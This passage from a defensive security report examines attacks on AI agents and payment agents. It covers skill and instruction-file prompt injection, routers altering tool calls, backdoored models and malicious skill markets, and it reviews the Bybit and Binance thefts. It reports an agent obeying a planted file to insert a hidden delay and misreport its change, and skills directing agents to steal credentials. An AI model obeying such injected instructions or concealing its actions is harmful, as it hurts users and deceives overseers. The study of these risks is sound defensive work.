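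These results are stronger evidence that models obey the inserted text than that the text would escape notice. In the main tests, Liu and colleagues scored the text only on whether it got the package into the output, and they allowed the skill to name the package openly. In a separate test, the success rate fell to zero when they removed the name or heavily obscured it. The text therefore has to give the model enough information to produce the name, and a careful reviewer could find that information. The attack also generally worked less well in longer skills. In a medium-length skill, for example, its success rate against Llama fell from 79% to 57%.

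Automated reviewers often missed the problem anyway. Of three tools that scanned the skill's text with fixed rules, two flagged nothing and the third rated the risk as low. Only one of four reviewers based on language models or agents caught the skills. A commercial sandbox, which runs a skill and monitors its behavior, caught them all. The researchers then revised one skill in response to the warnings. The reviewer that had caught it no longer flagged it, and the sandbox rated it suspicious instead of malicious. The package still appeared in 66% of tasks, down from 90% before the revision.

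The study counted package names in the models' output but did not test whether an agent would install the packages. It also used fairly small open models, not commercial coding agents with their own system prompts and checks. An agent that looked up the package before installing it might notice that it was new and had few users.

For a payment agent, the closest equivalent is a decision that the user leaves open. If the firm asks its agent to convert euros to USDC, a skill could recommend a particular exchange contract or seller of price data. A skill has much less opportunity to redirect a payment to a supplier the firm has named, because it would have to contradict the request. The package experiment is therefore better evidence about trades and purchases than about invoice payments.

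### Instruction files that other software writes

A hostile package can give instructions to an AI agent as well as run its own code. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes how the company's security testers used one to instruct Codex, which reads a project's instructions from a file called AGENTS.md. The testers built a small program that depended on a library they had tampered with, then asked Codex to change the greeting the program printed.

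While Codex worked on the task, the library ran and wrote a new instruction file into the project. Codex treated the file as the project's own rules. It inserted a five-minute delay into the program and left the greeting unchanged. As the file instructed, it left the delay out of its summary, which described the change the developer had requested, and added a comment asking other AI systems not to mention the delay.

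This was a single scenario, and NVIDIA gives no success rate. It does show a redirected action, though, since the agent changed the code and misreported what it had done. The delay was still visible in the published change, so anyone who read the code instead of the summary could have found it.

OpenAI reviewed the finding in the summer of 2025 and decided not to change anything. It argued that the attack added little risk, because someone who controls a package can already run code. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment but maintains that redirecting the agent extends the existing risk in a new way.

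OpenAI's argument works best when the package can already reach everything the agent can. A firm with a wallet may instead keep its keys in a separate signing service that accepts requests only from the agent. A hostile package then can't sign a payment on its own, but it might write an instruction file that gets the agent to request the signature. If the package can find the agent's login for the service, it doesn't need the file. So the extra risk from the file depends on how well the firm has separated the agent's authority from the other software on the machine.

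An attacker can also deliver an instruction file without a package. In October 2026, Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* reported on tests by Forever Security, a company whose software monitors coding agents. A website can save a text file to a user's Downloads folder without asking. If the user later starts a coding agent in that folder, the agent may read the file as instructions for the project. The researchers began testing after finding such a file on a customer's computer.

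According to Forever Security, Codex followed the file and installed the named package in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless substitute for the malicious package. The researchers wrote a different file for Claude Code, which followed it about 50% of the time. These are a vendor's own figures, and Help Net Security doesn't report the number of attempts or the model versions. The two attacks also had different aims, so the percentages don't show which agent is safer, although the researchers say Claude was much harder to fool.

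The Claude Code attack is the more relevant one for an agent with a wallet. The agent followed instructions in a text file and changed a setting so that its requests went to the attacker's server instead of Anthropic's. Those requests contained the user's login token, which the researchers used to take over the account. This resembles key theft, but the server could also pose as the model and send back its own commands, as a malicious router could.

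Forever Security's researchers argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as intended. That seems too lenient on the design. An agent can't tell from a file's name and location who wrote it, but the software could ask the user before trusting a new instruction file, or prevent all such files from changing where requests go.

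### Answers changed after the model has finished

A router doesn't have to persuade the model of anything. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, write a model's answer as

r = (x, c)

where x is the explanation a person reads and c is the tool call that the software carries out. The router replaces c with c′. The attack succeeds if c′ leads to a different action while everything the user can inspect still looks plausible.

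The router changes the address after the model has issued a correct request to pay the supplier, so the model's good behavior doesn't prevent the attack. The model may be able to detect the changed address when the result appears in its next prompt, but that prompt also passes through the router, which can change the address back. By then the payment may have settled.

Luo and colleagues tested the attack on five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, using their own copy of a popular open-source router. Their test closest to payments used the simulated bank in AgentDojo, the framework on which CrAIBench was built. There, altered calls achieved the attacker's goal in 81.2% of cases with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 15.3% for the strongest baseline attack. Four defenses designed for prompt injection left the rate between 75.8% and 81.2%, in one case after the researchers adapted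 the attack to the defense.

As the researchers acknowledge, prompt injection has to get the model to follow the injected instructions, whereas the router skips that step. The large gap therefore doesn't mean that the router attack is more sophisticated. The comparison shows that protection against prompt injection is nearly irrelevant to router attacks.

Even so, altered calls didn't always succeed. On another benchmark, the Agent Security Bench, they worked in 61.9% of cases with Claude Opus 4.6 and in 94% to 99% with the other four models. Some may have failed because the model saw the results of an action it never requested and stopped cooperating. That could disrupt an attack that takes several steps, but it wouldn't protect the invoice, since a thief needs to alter only one transfer.

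The researchers also had the router insert security flaws into code. On 12 bug reports from the web framework Django, each tried with five models, the altered patches failed a hidden security check in 69.0% of runs, compared with 10.5% for honest patches. Only 51.7% of the altered patches passed the public tests, compared with around 60% of the honest ones, so the public tests can't have passed in all of the 69.0%, as Luo and colleagues say they did. The evidence is clearer from APPS, a collection of programming exercises, where 99.7% of the altered solutions that passed the tests contained the planted weakness.

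The researchers slightly overstate their case when they conclude that nothing a developer normally looks at reveals the attack. The altered line is visible in the code to anyone who recognizes it as dangerous, and they concede that a program inspecting the edits could catch some of them. They also used the same model to reword the text around each change so that the style would match, but a statistical test of whether the text still followed the model's usual patterns flagged 54.2% of those runs. The rewording also roughly doubled the tokens used on the affected turns, which an operator might notice on the bill.

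### What coding agents do with an altered answer

*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* tests how coding agents handle malicious tool calls inserted by a router. The researchers wrote 400 such calls, most of them shell commands, and inserted them into the traffic of Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. They tried each call in three real software tasks, for a total of 1,200 runs per setting. To keep the runs comparable, the router replayed recorded model answers and changed only the one chosen to carry the malicious call.

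The router tampered with the model's answer in one of four ways. It replaced the whole answer, added its own call after the genuine ones, added a call and rewrote the explanation to match, or had a model generate the whole answer afresh. Without extra protection, none of the four agents blocked any malicious calls under any of these methods.

The researchers first set the agents to run everything without asking, then tried stricter settings, and the agents still blocked nothing. Claude Code has a planning mode in which the agent should only read files. The researchers found that this restriction was in the prompt, so the model would follow it but the software would still run a call that the router had added. Some agents ask a language model to review risky actions, but those requests went through the same router, which could tamper with the verdict too.

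To test automated behavior, the researchers excluded Claude Code's default setting, in which a person approves each action. The zeros therefore don't apply to an attentive user who reads each command. Replaying recorded answers also gives a live model little opportunity to flag a problem on the next turn. The experiment mainly shows that the surrounding software will carry out a well-formed call, whoever wrote it.

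The agents often completed the user's original task as well. In another test of Claude Code with four models, the share of tasks completed fell by less than one percentage point for two models and by about seven points for the other two.

Two added checks helped somewhat. A list of permitted web domains and packages stopped only 31% to 44% of the malicious calls, because many harmful commands involve neither a domain nor a package. A separate model that reviewed each call over a direct connection that bypassed the router stopped 39% to 64%. Of the calls that the reviewing model blocked, 9% to 53% were harmless, depending on the model and the method of attack.

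A list of permitted recipients should work much better for payments than a list of domains works for shell commands, because a simple transfer has only one recipient and one amount, while a shell command can do damage in many ways. Luo and colleagues propose a more general remedy, in which the model's provider signs the tool call so that the agent can detect if it has been altered.

### Backdoors in the model

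A signature on the answer wouldn't help if the model itself were corrupt. An attacker who trains a model, or publishes a modified copy of one, can give it a backdoor, meaning a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The attacker does this through ordinary fine-tuning on mostly normal examples, plus a few that pair the trigger with the action they want. In the invoice case, the trigger might be a certain supplier's name, and the action might be a payment to the attacker's address.

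Patlan and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to protect transfers from false memories. An attacker could also use fine-tuning to misdirect transfers.

The operator would find the backdoor hard to discover by testing, because a backdoored model can score as well as a clean one when the trigger is absent. A fingerprint of the model's files proves only that they are the ones the publisher released. The operator also can't rely on the model to detect the backdoor, because the hostile behavior is part of how the model makes decisions. A convincing experiment on payment agents would have to report how often the model misdirects payments with the trigger, how often it does so without the trigger, and how well it handles ordinary tasks. The first measurement isn't enough because a model that is simply unreliable could also misdirect payments when the trigger is present.

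A backdoored model can still only request a payment, and the wallet's limits apply to that request just as they would if the model had been tricked by a false invoice.

### How far the experiments carry over to payments

The published tests differ in what the victim had to do, whether the model had a chance to resist, and how close the test came to a real action.

| Experiment | Must the victim install something? | Could the model notice beforehand? | What the test measured |
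|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, tool code | Yes, a tool | No, unless it inspects the code | Harm when a test program ran the tool |
| *MCPTox*, tool descriptions | Yes, or connect to a server | Yes | Influence of a description on the agent |
| Liu and colleagues, skills | Yes, a skill | Yes | A package name in the model's output |
| NVIDIA, instruction file | Yes, a package | Yes | Changed code, in one scenario |
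| Forever Security, instruction file | No, but the agent must run in the affected folder | Yes | An installation or a changed setting |
| Luo and colleagues, altered answers | No, but traffic must pass through the router | No | The attacker's goal in simulated tasks, and flaws in code |
| *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, altered answers | No, but traffic must pass through the router | No | Whether the agent ran an added call |

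Of these experiments, the ones with routers apply most directly to payments. A transfer is a tool call, and the software runs valid calls regardless of what they do. The banking test supports this, though it used simulated money. An operator who uses an outside router and has no independent check on recipients should assume that the router can redirect payments. These tests can't show how likely a particular router is to do so.

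The results for skills and instruction files are harder to apply because they depend on the model's judgment. A model that accepts an unfamiliar package as part of routine work might be more suspicious of an unfamiliar payment address, or it might be less suspicious if the skill is about payments and the user has never named the recipient. We can't tell which from success rates on coding tasks. Newer models may also resist these attacks better, although Forever Security's figures give little reason to count on it.

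Coding agents can also put a wallet at risk without holding one. Many developers use them to write payment software. A steered agent could add a hostile package to that software, and the package could later copy the wallet's key. An altered edit could replace a supplier's payment address in the code. The program would then send money to the wrong party every time it ran, even if it contained no language model.

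## Measurements of skill markets, tool servers and model routers

The router experiments in the last section used a router that was already malicious. Several groups have tried to count how many real components are hostile by buying access to routers, scanning skill markets and cataloguing MCP servers. Their counts show that hostile components are available, but are weaker evidence of how likely an operator is to encounter one.

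### Testing 428 routers

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 428 model routers in *Your Agent Is Mine*. They bought access to 28 on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and in Shopify shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. One paid router and eight free ones put malicious code into the tool calls they returned. The researchers also sent login details through the routers as bait, and in 17 cases somebody later used them. In one case somebody emptied an Ethereum wallet whose key the researchers had planted.

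*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a commentary that quotes the full paper, describes the method. The researchers opened an account with each router and ran a coding agent through it in an isolated environment, on tasks that led the agent to run commands, install packages and edit files. They executed every tool call the router returned and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and new processes. A router counted as injecting code only if it rewrote a call into a command or package that an attacker controlled.

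That test can't detect a router that copies secrets and passes everything on unchanged, so the researchers planted canary credentials, which are working logins that exist only to reveal their own use. They passed logins for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, through the routers and watched for activity under those logins. Nobody else had a reason to know them, so any activity meant that someone had taken them from the traffic. The private key worked the same way. It controlled an address holding less than $50 in ether, and any transfer out of that address would be visible on the public ledger.

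A canary shows that someone used a secret but not who took it. Routers often buy their access from other routers, so a request may pass through a reseller, a larger aggregator and a well-known service, each able to read it, before it reaches the model's provider. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026), another commentary, points out that any of these services could have leaked the AWS logins. Canaries also can't detect a thief who copies a login but never uses it, so more than 17 routers may have leaked secrets.

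The ether was lost to key theft, because somebody copied the private key in transit. An agent that keeps its key away from the model, as ElizaOS does, has no reason to send the key through a router. It would still be exposed to the nine routers that rewrote tool calls, because those changed what the agent did with its own permissions. The test tasks involved commands and packages, so it is unknown whether any of the nine would have changed the recipient of a payment.

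Nine of the 428 routers sampled (2.1%) were malicious, but the sample doesn't represent all routers. It came mostly from Chinese-language markets for resold and shared access, and most of the free routers ran one of two open-source programs. Liu and colleagues left out services for large firms and those that require an invitation. Only 28 of the routers were paid, and one of these was malicious. Even if the 28 had been chosen at random, that result would be compatible with a true rate among paid routers anywhere from 0.1% to 18%.

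The test may also have missed routers that are malicious only under conditions it never met. One of the nine it found injected code only after the first 50 requests. Another did so only when the agent was running commands without asking its user and the project was written in Rust or Go. The share of routers that are malicious may also differ from the share of traffic they handle, since one popular service may handle more requests than a hundred obscure ones.

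### Decoy keys and decoy relays

Liu and colleagues also ran two studies of how an honest-looking router can expose its customers. In the first, they deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI access keys on Chinese forums and in chat groups that router operators frequent. Strangers used the key to run more than seven sessions of the coding agent Codex and generate 100 million tokens, here meaning the small units of text that model companies bill for. The logs didn't show whether router operators or other people had picked up the key.

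In the second study, the researchers deliberately set up poorly protected relays, which are servers that forward model requests, on 20 web domains and 20 other internet addresses. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that these decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorized access attempts from 147 addresses. Other services then began sending their own customers' requests through the decoys. This traffic included 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines and exposed 99 credentials.

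In 401 of those 440 sessions (91%), the agent was running tool calls without asking a person. A hostile decoy operator could have altered a command in any of the 440, and in those 401 nobody would have had a chance to refuse it.

The 91% applies only to sessions that reached the decoys, and people who buy resold access may not be typical Codex users. Still, the decoys reveal a risk that the test of 428 routers couldn't. A user configures only the first router and can't see where it sends the request next, so choosing an honest router isn't enough if it buys access from a careless or hostile one.

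OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap* summarizes an August 2026 report of a similar but unplanned case from the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks on the internet. A researcher's decoy imitated a model service, and someone offered it to others as a free service. A real coding agent then connected to the decoy and sent its session history, the output of file commands and a list of the tools on its user's machine.

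### Twenty relays and no injected code

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, found no injected code in their sample. They sent programming and setup questions to 20 relays offering GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both, and repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. They screened 3,332 answers for suspicious packages, commands and web addresses, and people reviewed everything the screening flagged and found it harmless.

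This is compatible with the earlier study. Wu and colleagues sent single questions containing no secrets and ran no tools, so a router that attacks only during long automated sessions would have behaved normally. They also chose services with English websites that accept cards or PayPal, whereas many of the routers in the earlier study came from Chinese resellers. And if 2.1% of relays injected code, a random sample of only 20 would include none of them about 65% of the time.

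In the first round, four relays returned tool calls even though the request forbade them. There were 30 such calls, 24 of them from one relay, and the official services returned none. The calls named a dummy tool, the researchers didn't run them, and none appeared in the second round, so they are poor evidence of an attack. The relay, the model's provider or a faulty conversion between formats may have caused them. But software that runs every well-formed call it receives, as the coding agents in the last section did, would have run these too.

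A relay may also use a different model from the one the operator chose. Answers to factual and reasoning questions differed measurably from the official model's at seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price, and at two of the ten that didn't. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and some answers could have differed because a relay added its own instructions.

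A payment agent could lose money if a relay replaces its model with a cheaper one. In the test with real USDC payments described earlier, GPT-6 Luna passed far fewer of the adversarial tasks than GPT-6 Astra. Wu and colleagues simulated a relay that sometimes answers with Luna instead of Astra. Their check detected the swap in 77.7% of simulations when Luna supplied half of the answers, but in only 4.0% when it supplied a quarter. A firm that tested its agent on the official service could therefore be running a much weaker agent some of the time without knowing it.

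Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for the same request. Their operators may have overstated the count to charge more, or they may have added their own instructions to the prompt. If they added instructions, the firm's agent is reading text written by a company the firm knows little about.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Skill markets are easier to measure because the files are public. Many of the counts concern ClawHub, a market for users of OpenClaw, the open-source assistant that several of the memory benchmarks tested. The security company Koi (2026) scanned all 2,857 skills on ClawHub early in the year and reported 341 as malicious. By 16 February, the market had grown to more than 10,700 skills and Koi's count of malicious ones had reached 824.

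Koi attributed 335 of the first 341 malicious skills to a single campaign. The documentation for these skills included a step to install a helper program, which was malware. On Macs it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent by the month. It copies passwords, browser data and the contents of more than 60 kinds of crypto wallet. The remaining six used other methods. Two provided working searches of the prediction market Polymarket but contained a hidden line that gave the attacker control of the machine whenever somebody ran a search. Another posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's configuration file to the attacker.

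Other groups found much of the same campaign. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports more than 230 malicious skills on ClawHub and the code-hosting site GitHub between 27 January and 1 February. OpenSourceMalware, which tracks hostile packages, counted 28 skills in a first wave and 386 in a second. SlowMist, a blockchain security company, counted 472. These counts overlap, so they can't be added together. Koi and OpenSourceMalware, for instance, both list the same control server.

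That overlap is also a reason to trust the basic finding, since several groups described the same campaign. Koi also published the names of the skills and fingerprints of the malware for others to check. Such checks matter because most of these counts come from companies that sell protection. Koi has an obvious interest in a frightening number, as its report ends by recommending its own scanner, which users install as a skill. A category such as "high-risk" is harder to check, so a vendor has more room to exaggerate.

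### How 12% and 2% can both be correct

Koi's first scan classed about 12% of skills as malicious. Straiker, another security company, examined 3,505 ClawHub skills and classed 71 as malicious, or about 2%. It called another 73 high-risk, and including them would raise the share to about 4%. Results vary even more widely among studies that use other definitions or larger collections.

| Study | Skills examined | What it counted | Number | Share |
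|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first scan | 2,857 | Malicious | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, by 16 February | More than 10,700 | Malicious | 824 | About 7.7% |
| Straiker | 3,505 | Malicious | 71 | 2.0% |
| Snyk | About 3,980 | At least one critical security issue | 534 | 13.4% |
| Snyk | About 3,980 | Any security flaw | 1,467 | 36.8% |
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 | At least one vulnerability | About 8,100 | 26.1% |
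| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | Confirmed malicious | 157 | 0.16% |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 134,934 | Malicious and concealed | 82 | 0.06% |

The date of a scan matters most when one attacker is responsible for most of the malicious skills. If ClawHub had removed the main campaign's 335 skills just before Koi's scan, Koi would have found six malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%. Koi sent ClawHub its list for removal, so later scans probably examined a partly cleaned market to which attackers were adding new skills. The share of malicious skills seems to have been highest in the early weeks. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, Bitdefender found malicious code in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analyzed from that period. Straiker's 3,505 skills are more than the whole market Koi first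 scanned and far fewer than the market two weeks into February, so they must be either a snapshot from between those dates or a sample.

Koi's later figure of 7.7% divides a running total of 824 malicious skills, which may include some that ClawHub had already removed, by the 10,700 skills on the market on one day. The malicious share of the skills available that day could therefore have been considerably lower.

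Most of the differences in the rest of the table come from definitions. A vulnerable skill has a flaw that somebody could exploit, such as an access key left in its code, while a malicious skill is written to do harm. Snyk, which sells security tools to developers, includes malware, prompt injection and exposed secrets among its critical issues, so its 13.4% can include honest skills whose authors made careless mistakes. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), an academic study, counted vulnerabilities in this broader sense.

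Numbers can also change meaning as others repeat them. Straiker writes that a Snyk audit found prompt injection payloads in roughly a third of the packages, but the nearest figure in Snyk's own account appears to be the 36.8%, which is the share of packages with a flaw of any kind.

Confirmed malice is a much stricter category. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), first issued as *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. About 80% of them contained three or more separate vulnerabilities. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) separates skills that hide their purpose from those whose purpose is stated openly. Some of the latter are labelled as stealers, and others are tools for security testers, who may have good reasons to use them. The table counts only the 82 skills that hide an attack behind a useful function.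 The study also flags openly malicious skills, because a harmless-looking skill could tell the agent to download one.

These counts are minimums because confirmation takes work. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 malicious skills confirmed by hand in an old copy of ClawHub, but there wasn't time to review everything the detectors had flagged. The paper counts all versions of a skill as one, but counts copies separately if the attacker published them under new names. Merging those copies would give far fewer malicious skills from the same files, possibly fewer than ten in Koi's first scan.

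The choice of skills to examine also affects the share. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), a study of what skills can access, scanned 6,309 listings on ClawHub and a market called skillsmp. It deliberately left out the most popular skills, which others already examine, and those that nobody installs. Publishers in the sample averaged 4.1 listings on skillsmp and 1.7 on ClawHub, so one bad publisher could change the skillsmp results much more.

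None of these shares is the probability that the next skill the firm installs will be malicious, because operators don't pick skills at random. An operator searching for a wallet tool sees a different selection from one searching for a calendar. Weighting each skill by how often people install it would give a better estimate.

### The family with 1.7 million installs

In August 2026, Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reported a group of malicious skills on skills.sh, a public market run by the web-hosting company Vercel. Their displayed install counts totaled more than 1.7 million. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, the attackers copied genuine skills and published them under similar names. The copies were harmless until they had many installs, and then the attackers added instructions for the agent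 to collect passwords, cloud logins and configuration files and send them out.

The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reports Zenity's warning that the 1.7 million figure counts downloads, not people. One developer may install a skill on several machines, and automated systems may reinstall it for every test. Someone who installed a harmless version and never updated it may not have received the hostile instructions, and others may never have used the skill they installed. Zenity Labs couldn't say how many people lost credentials, though it did observe servers collecting credentials when it ran the skills in a test environment.

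The counter is still some evidence of how visible the skills were. An archived page shows them on the market's trending list on 11 July, and they were still trending when Zenity Labs noticed them on 1 August. On 20 July, defenders caught another upload by the same attacker within an hour, so people were evidently watching some channels more closely than the skill market.

A single scan can miss skills that attackers make malicious later. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, which appeared in June, had examined 2,512 skills from skills.sh and flagged none. The skills that Zenity reported may not have been among them, may still have been harmless at the time, or may have escaped detection. Vercel and Microsoft took down the reported skills, but users who had already installed a copy have to delete it themselves.

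### MCP servers and the problem of remote code

The largest recent count comes from Ox Security, which sells software security products. Infosecurity Magazine reports that between July and October 2026 the company analyzed 542,207 open-source components from MCP servers, skill markets and the package registries npm and PyPI. Ox found tool poisoning or prompt injection in 22% of the MCP servers it had flagged and in 26% of the flagged skills.

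These percentages are shares of the components Ox flagged, not of everything it examined. If Ox flagged 1% of the MCP servers, about one in 450 of all the servers would contain tool poisoning or prompt injection, and if it flagged 10%, about one in 45 would. Infosecurity Magazine doesn't report how many components were flagged or how the 542,207 components Ox examined divide among the four sources, so the rate among all the servers could be almost anything below 22%.

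The percentages are more useful for comparing attack methods. Code that runs during installation or loading appeared in 16% of the flagged MCP servers and in none of the flagged skills. This fits how skills work, since a hostile skill can contain instructions for the agent to do the damage. Ox also found instructions to send data out in 44% of the flagged skills. That is more than the 26% with injection or poisoning, so Ox must put at least some of these instructions in another category. Another company could reasonably count them all as prompt injection and publish a much higher figure from the same files.

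Infosecurity Magazine also reports that 67% of MCP servers ran on machines controlled by their publisher. It's unclear whether this means 67% of all the servers or of the flagged ones, because the article gives the figure next to one that can only refer to flagged components, that 82% were malicious in the first version Ox observed. An operator who connects to a remote server can read the source code that the publisher has posted but can't independently verify that the server is running it. The publisher can also send different answers to different customers, and an outside scanner would see only the answers sent to it.

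The 82% figure suggests a limit to defenses that watch for changes. Locking a component to the version a firm approved would have protected anyone who approved Zenity's copied skills while they were still harmless, but it does nothing against a component that was malicious from the start. Some of the 82% could have had a clean version earlier, because "first observed" means first seen by Ox.

An earlier Ox study, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*, analyzed 15,465 servers in three registries and found that they used 5,095 different host names. More than 2% of those names, or at least 100, no longer led anywhere, and some were for sale. Whoever buys such a name can put a new server at the old address without taking over an author's or registry's account. An agent that still has the address in its settings could then connect to the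 buyer's server under the approval its operator gave to the original one.

The same article mentions a 2025 count by Backslash Security, which found severe flaws in about 70 of 7,000 MCP servers. As with skills, these are weaknesses, not attacks. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found that the programs connecting agents to servers have no mechanism to verify a model's output. If a hostile server misleads the model, there is therefore no further check at that point.

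### How many target crypto users

Koi's report has the clearest figures on crypto-themed skills, though it covers only one campaign and a few neighboring skills. Its categories for wallet and trading tools, Polymarket bots, Ethereum fee trackers and searches for lost bitcoin add up to 163 skills, or nearly half of the 341. The count is approximate because Koi's categories add up to 345. OpenSourceMalware gives a single description for its 386 skills, which it says posed as tools for automated crypto trading. The two groups may have classified similar skills differently or collected different parts of the campaign.

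Attackers can find victims who own crypto by disguising malware as a crypto tool. But the malware in the main campaign would also steal crypto from anyone who installed the fake YouTube tool and kept a wallet on the same machine. The share of skills with crypto names therefore probably understates how many could steal crypto. It also overstates the evidence of attacks on agents that hold wallets, because these skills targeted the computer owner's keys and passwords and didn't need an agent that could pay.

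*MalSkillBench* (2026) supports this distinction with 703 malicious skills from public ClawHub collections. Most were familiar supply chain attacks delivered as skills, with results such as stolen credentials and malicious code running on the victim's machine. An agent can mistake a request for credentials for a normal part of setting up a tool, which helps the attacker. A few skills targeted the agent itself. Two described it as an autonomous being that should expand and evolve, and a helper script rewrote the agent's prompt to match. This redirects the agent's goals, although no payment was involved. Straiker's collection contains a closer example for wallets, a skill called bob-p2p.

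None of these studies counted redirected payments, and scanning files would be a poor way to do it, because a skill that names a dishonest seller looks much like one that names an honest seller. To find out which components redirect money, researchers could give a test agent a funded wallet, have it make ordinary purchases with each component installed, and compare every transfer with the task. Liu and colleagues tested commands in an equivalent way by running each tool call a router returned. They also planted an Ethereum key, and a balance under $50 was enough to attract a thief.

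## Reported attacks on agents, their developers and their users

A market scan can find a hostile skill that nobody ever used, whereas incident investigators start with missing money or an infected project and trace it back to the component that let the attacker in. The two largest crypto thefts on record, from the exchanges Bybit and Binance, both involved tampered software, but nobody has shown that an AI agent sent the money in either case. Agents and coding assistants played a larger part in several smaller cases, but it is much harder to find anyone who lost anything in those.

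### Bybit's altered signing page

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, most of it in ether. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korean hackers it calls TraderTraitor, but doesn't explain how they got access to the money. SecurityWeek's *FBI Says North Korea Hacked Bybit as Details of $1.5B Heist Emerge* reports that technical details came out the same week from Safe, which supplied the software for Bybit's multisignature wallet, and from Sygnia and Verichains, two security firms that investigated for Bybit.

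The attackers first took over the computer of a developer at Safe and used it to replace part of the code behind the web page where customers prepare and approve transactions. The new code acted only on transactions from Bybit's wallet and one other address, which the attackers may have used for testing. Bybit's signers saw a routine transfer between the company's own wallets on the page and approved it. But the transaction they signed replaced the smart contract code that governed the wallet, which gave the attackers control, and they emptied it. They restored the original page within minutes.

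This attack redirected human signers and didn't involve an AI agent. The signers used their own keys and authority, and nobody copied a key. Requiring several signatures didn't help because every signer relied on the same page. An agent that gets its transactions from someone else's page or plugin is exposed to much the same attack unless it checks them with software from a different supplier.

### Binance and the tampered installer

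On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.34 billion from Binance, roughly four times the amount stolen from Bybit. Binance published its first account five days later, and Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) quotes from it. The theft traces back to June, when an engineer who worked on Binance's wallet systems went looking for a popular AI coding tool and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program developers use to install software on a Mac. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned what his job was and who his colleagues were.

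In September, someone posing as a project director approached a second engineer through a job site. After two interviews, the engineer downloaded a code repository onto his work computer as a test, and malware in it gave the attackers control of the machine. On 20 October, they used that machine and an internal AI tool to take over the computers of two more engineers, including the man they had targeted in June. His computer contained a token that let anyone who had it run new programs on Binance's systems. Nine days later, the attackers ran a script that, according to Binance's preliminary findings, used the company's signing service.

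Whether this was a supply chain attack depends on how strictly the term is defined. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) reports that Binance traced the June download to a supply chain attack. But IBTimes UK's *Binance Hackers Used Fake Job Interview and Malicious Ad* (2026) reports that a person familiar with the incident told Reuters the tampered version came from an advertisement above the genuine one in search results. If so, the attackers imitated Homebrew without altering the real project. OWASP's list for agents would include an impersonated component, but a narrower definition would not.

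As far as Binance has established, the June download also gave the attackers only information. They got into the computer they used in October through the fake interview. They might well have failed to find the right people without the download, but the case is much better evidence about attacks that deceive employees than about attacks that corrupt software.

The theft required no copied wallet key. Help Net Security's *Binance hit by $6.3 billion theft* (2026) reports that Binance found no evidence of a leaked key. On Ethereum, the attackers used EIP-7702, a feature that lets an ordinary account authorize a smart contract to act for it. TRM Labs, a company that traces crypto payments, counted 50 such authorizations, all signed in advance. Somebody could have tricked Binance's staff into signing those, but that wouldn't explain the thefts on ten other blockchains, where wallets with different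 types of keys all produced valid signatures within about half an hour. TRM inferred that the attackers had compromised the signing system itself.

Tom's Hardware's *$6 billion Binance heist began with fake job interviews* reports that the transfers came from five internet-connected wallets and bypassed the normal withdrawal process. Coinbase's software kit for agents has the same weakness on a small scale, because its spending controls don't apply to code that calls the signing function directly. The Binance theft therefore also counts as redirection, but of a signing service rather than an agent.

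It isn't clear from Binance's description what the internal AI tool did. The attackers may have deceived a model into using its permissions for them, or they may have used the tool's existing access to other employees' computers, which came with the machine they controlled. Only the first would be redirection of an AI agent. Điện tử Ứng dụng's *Binance công bố điều tra sơ bộ* (2026), a Vietnamese press report, notes that Binance doesn't conclude that the AI made any of the transfers.

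The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) reports that by 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total stolen. The issuers of USDT and USDC froze most of that on the first night. Binance has also replaced 98% of the missing assets, but this figure counts money put back into the wallets, not money recovered from the thieves.

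Who carried out the attack, and how, is less settled. The FBI again named TraderTraitor, and North Korea denied it. Binance calls its findings preliminary and has asked independent firms to review them. A company describing its own breach has a reason to make the attack sound unstoppable. The vulnerability analyst Will Dormann objected to Binance's phrase "0-day malware", arguing that two employees had run malware that the company's security software failed to recognize.

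### A skill that sold agents a worthless token

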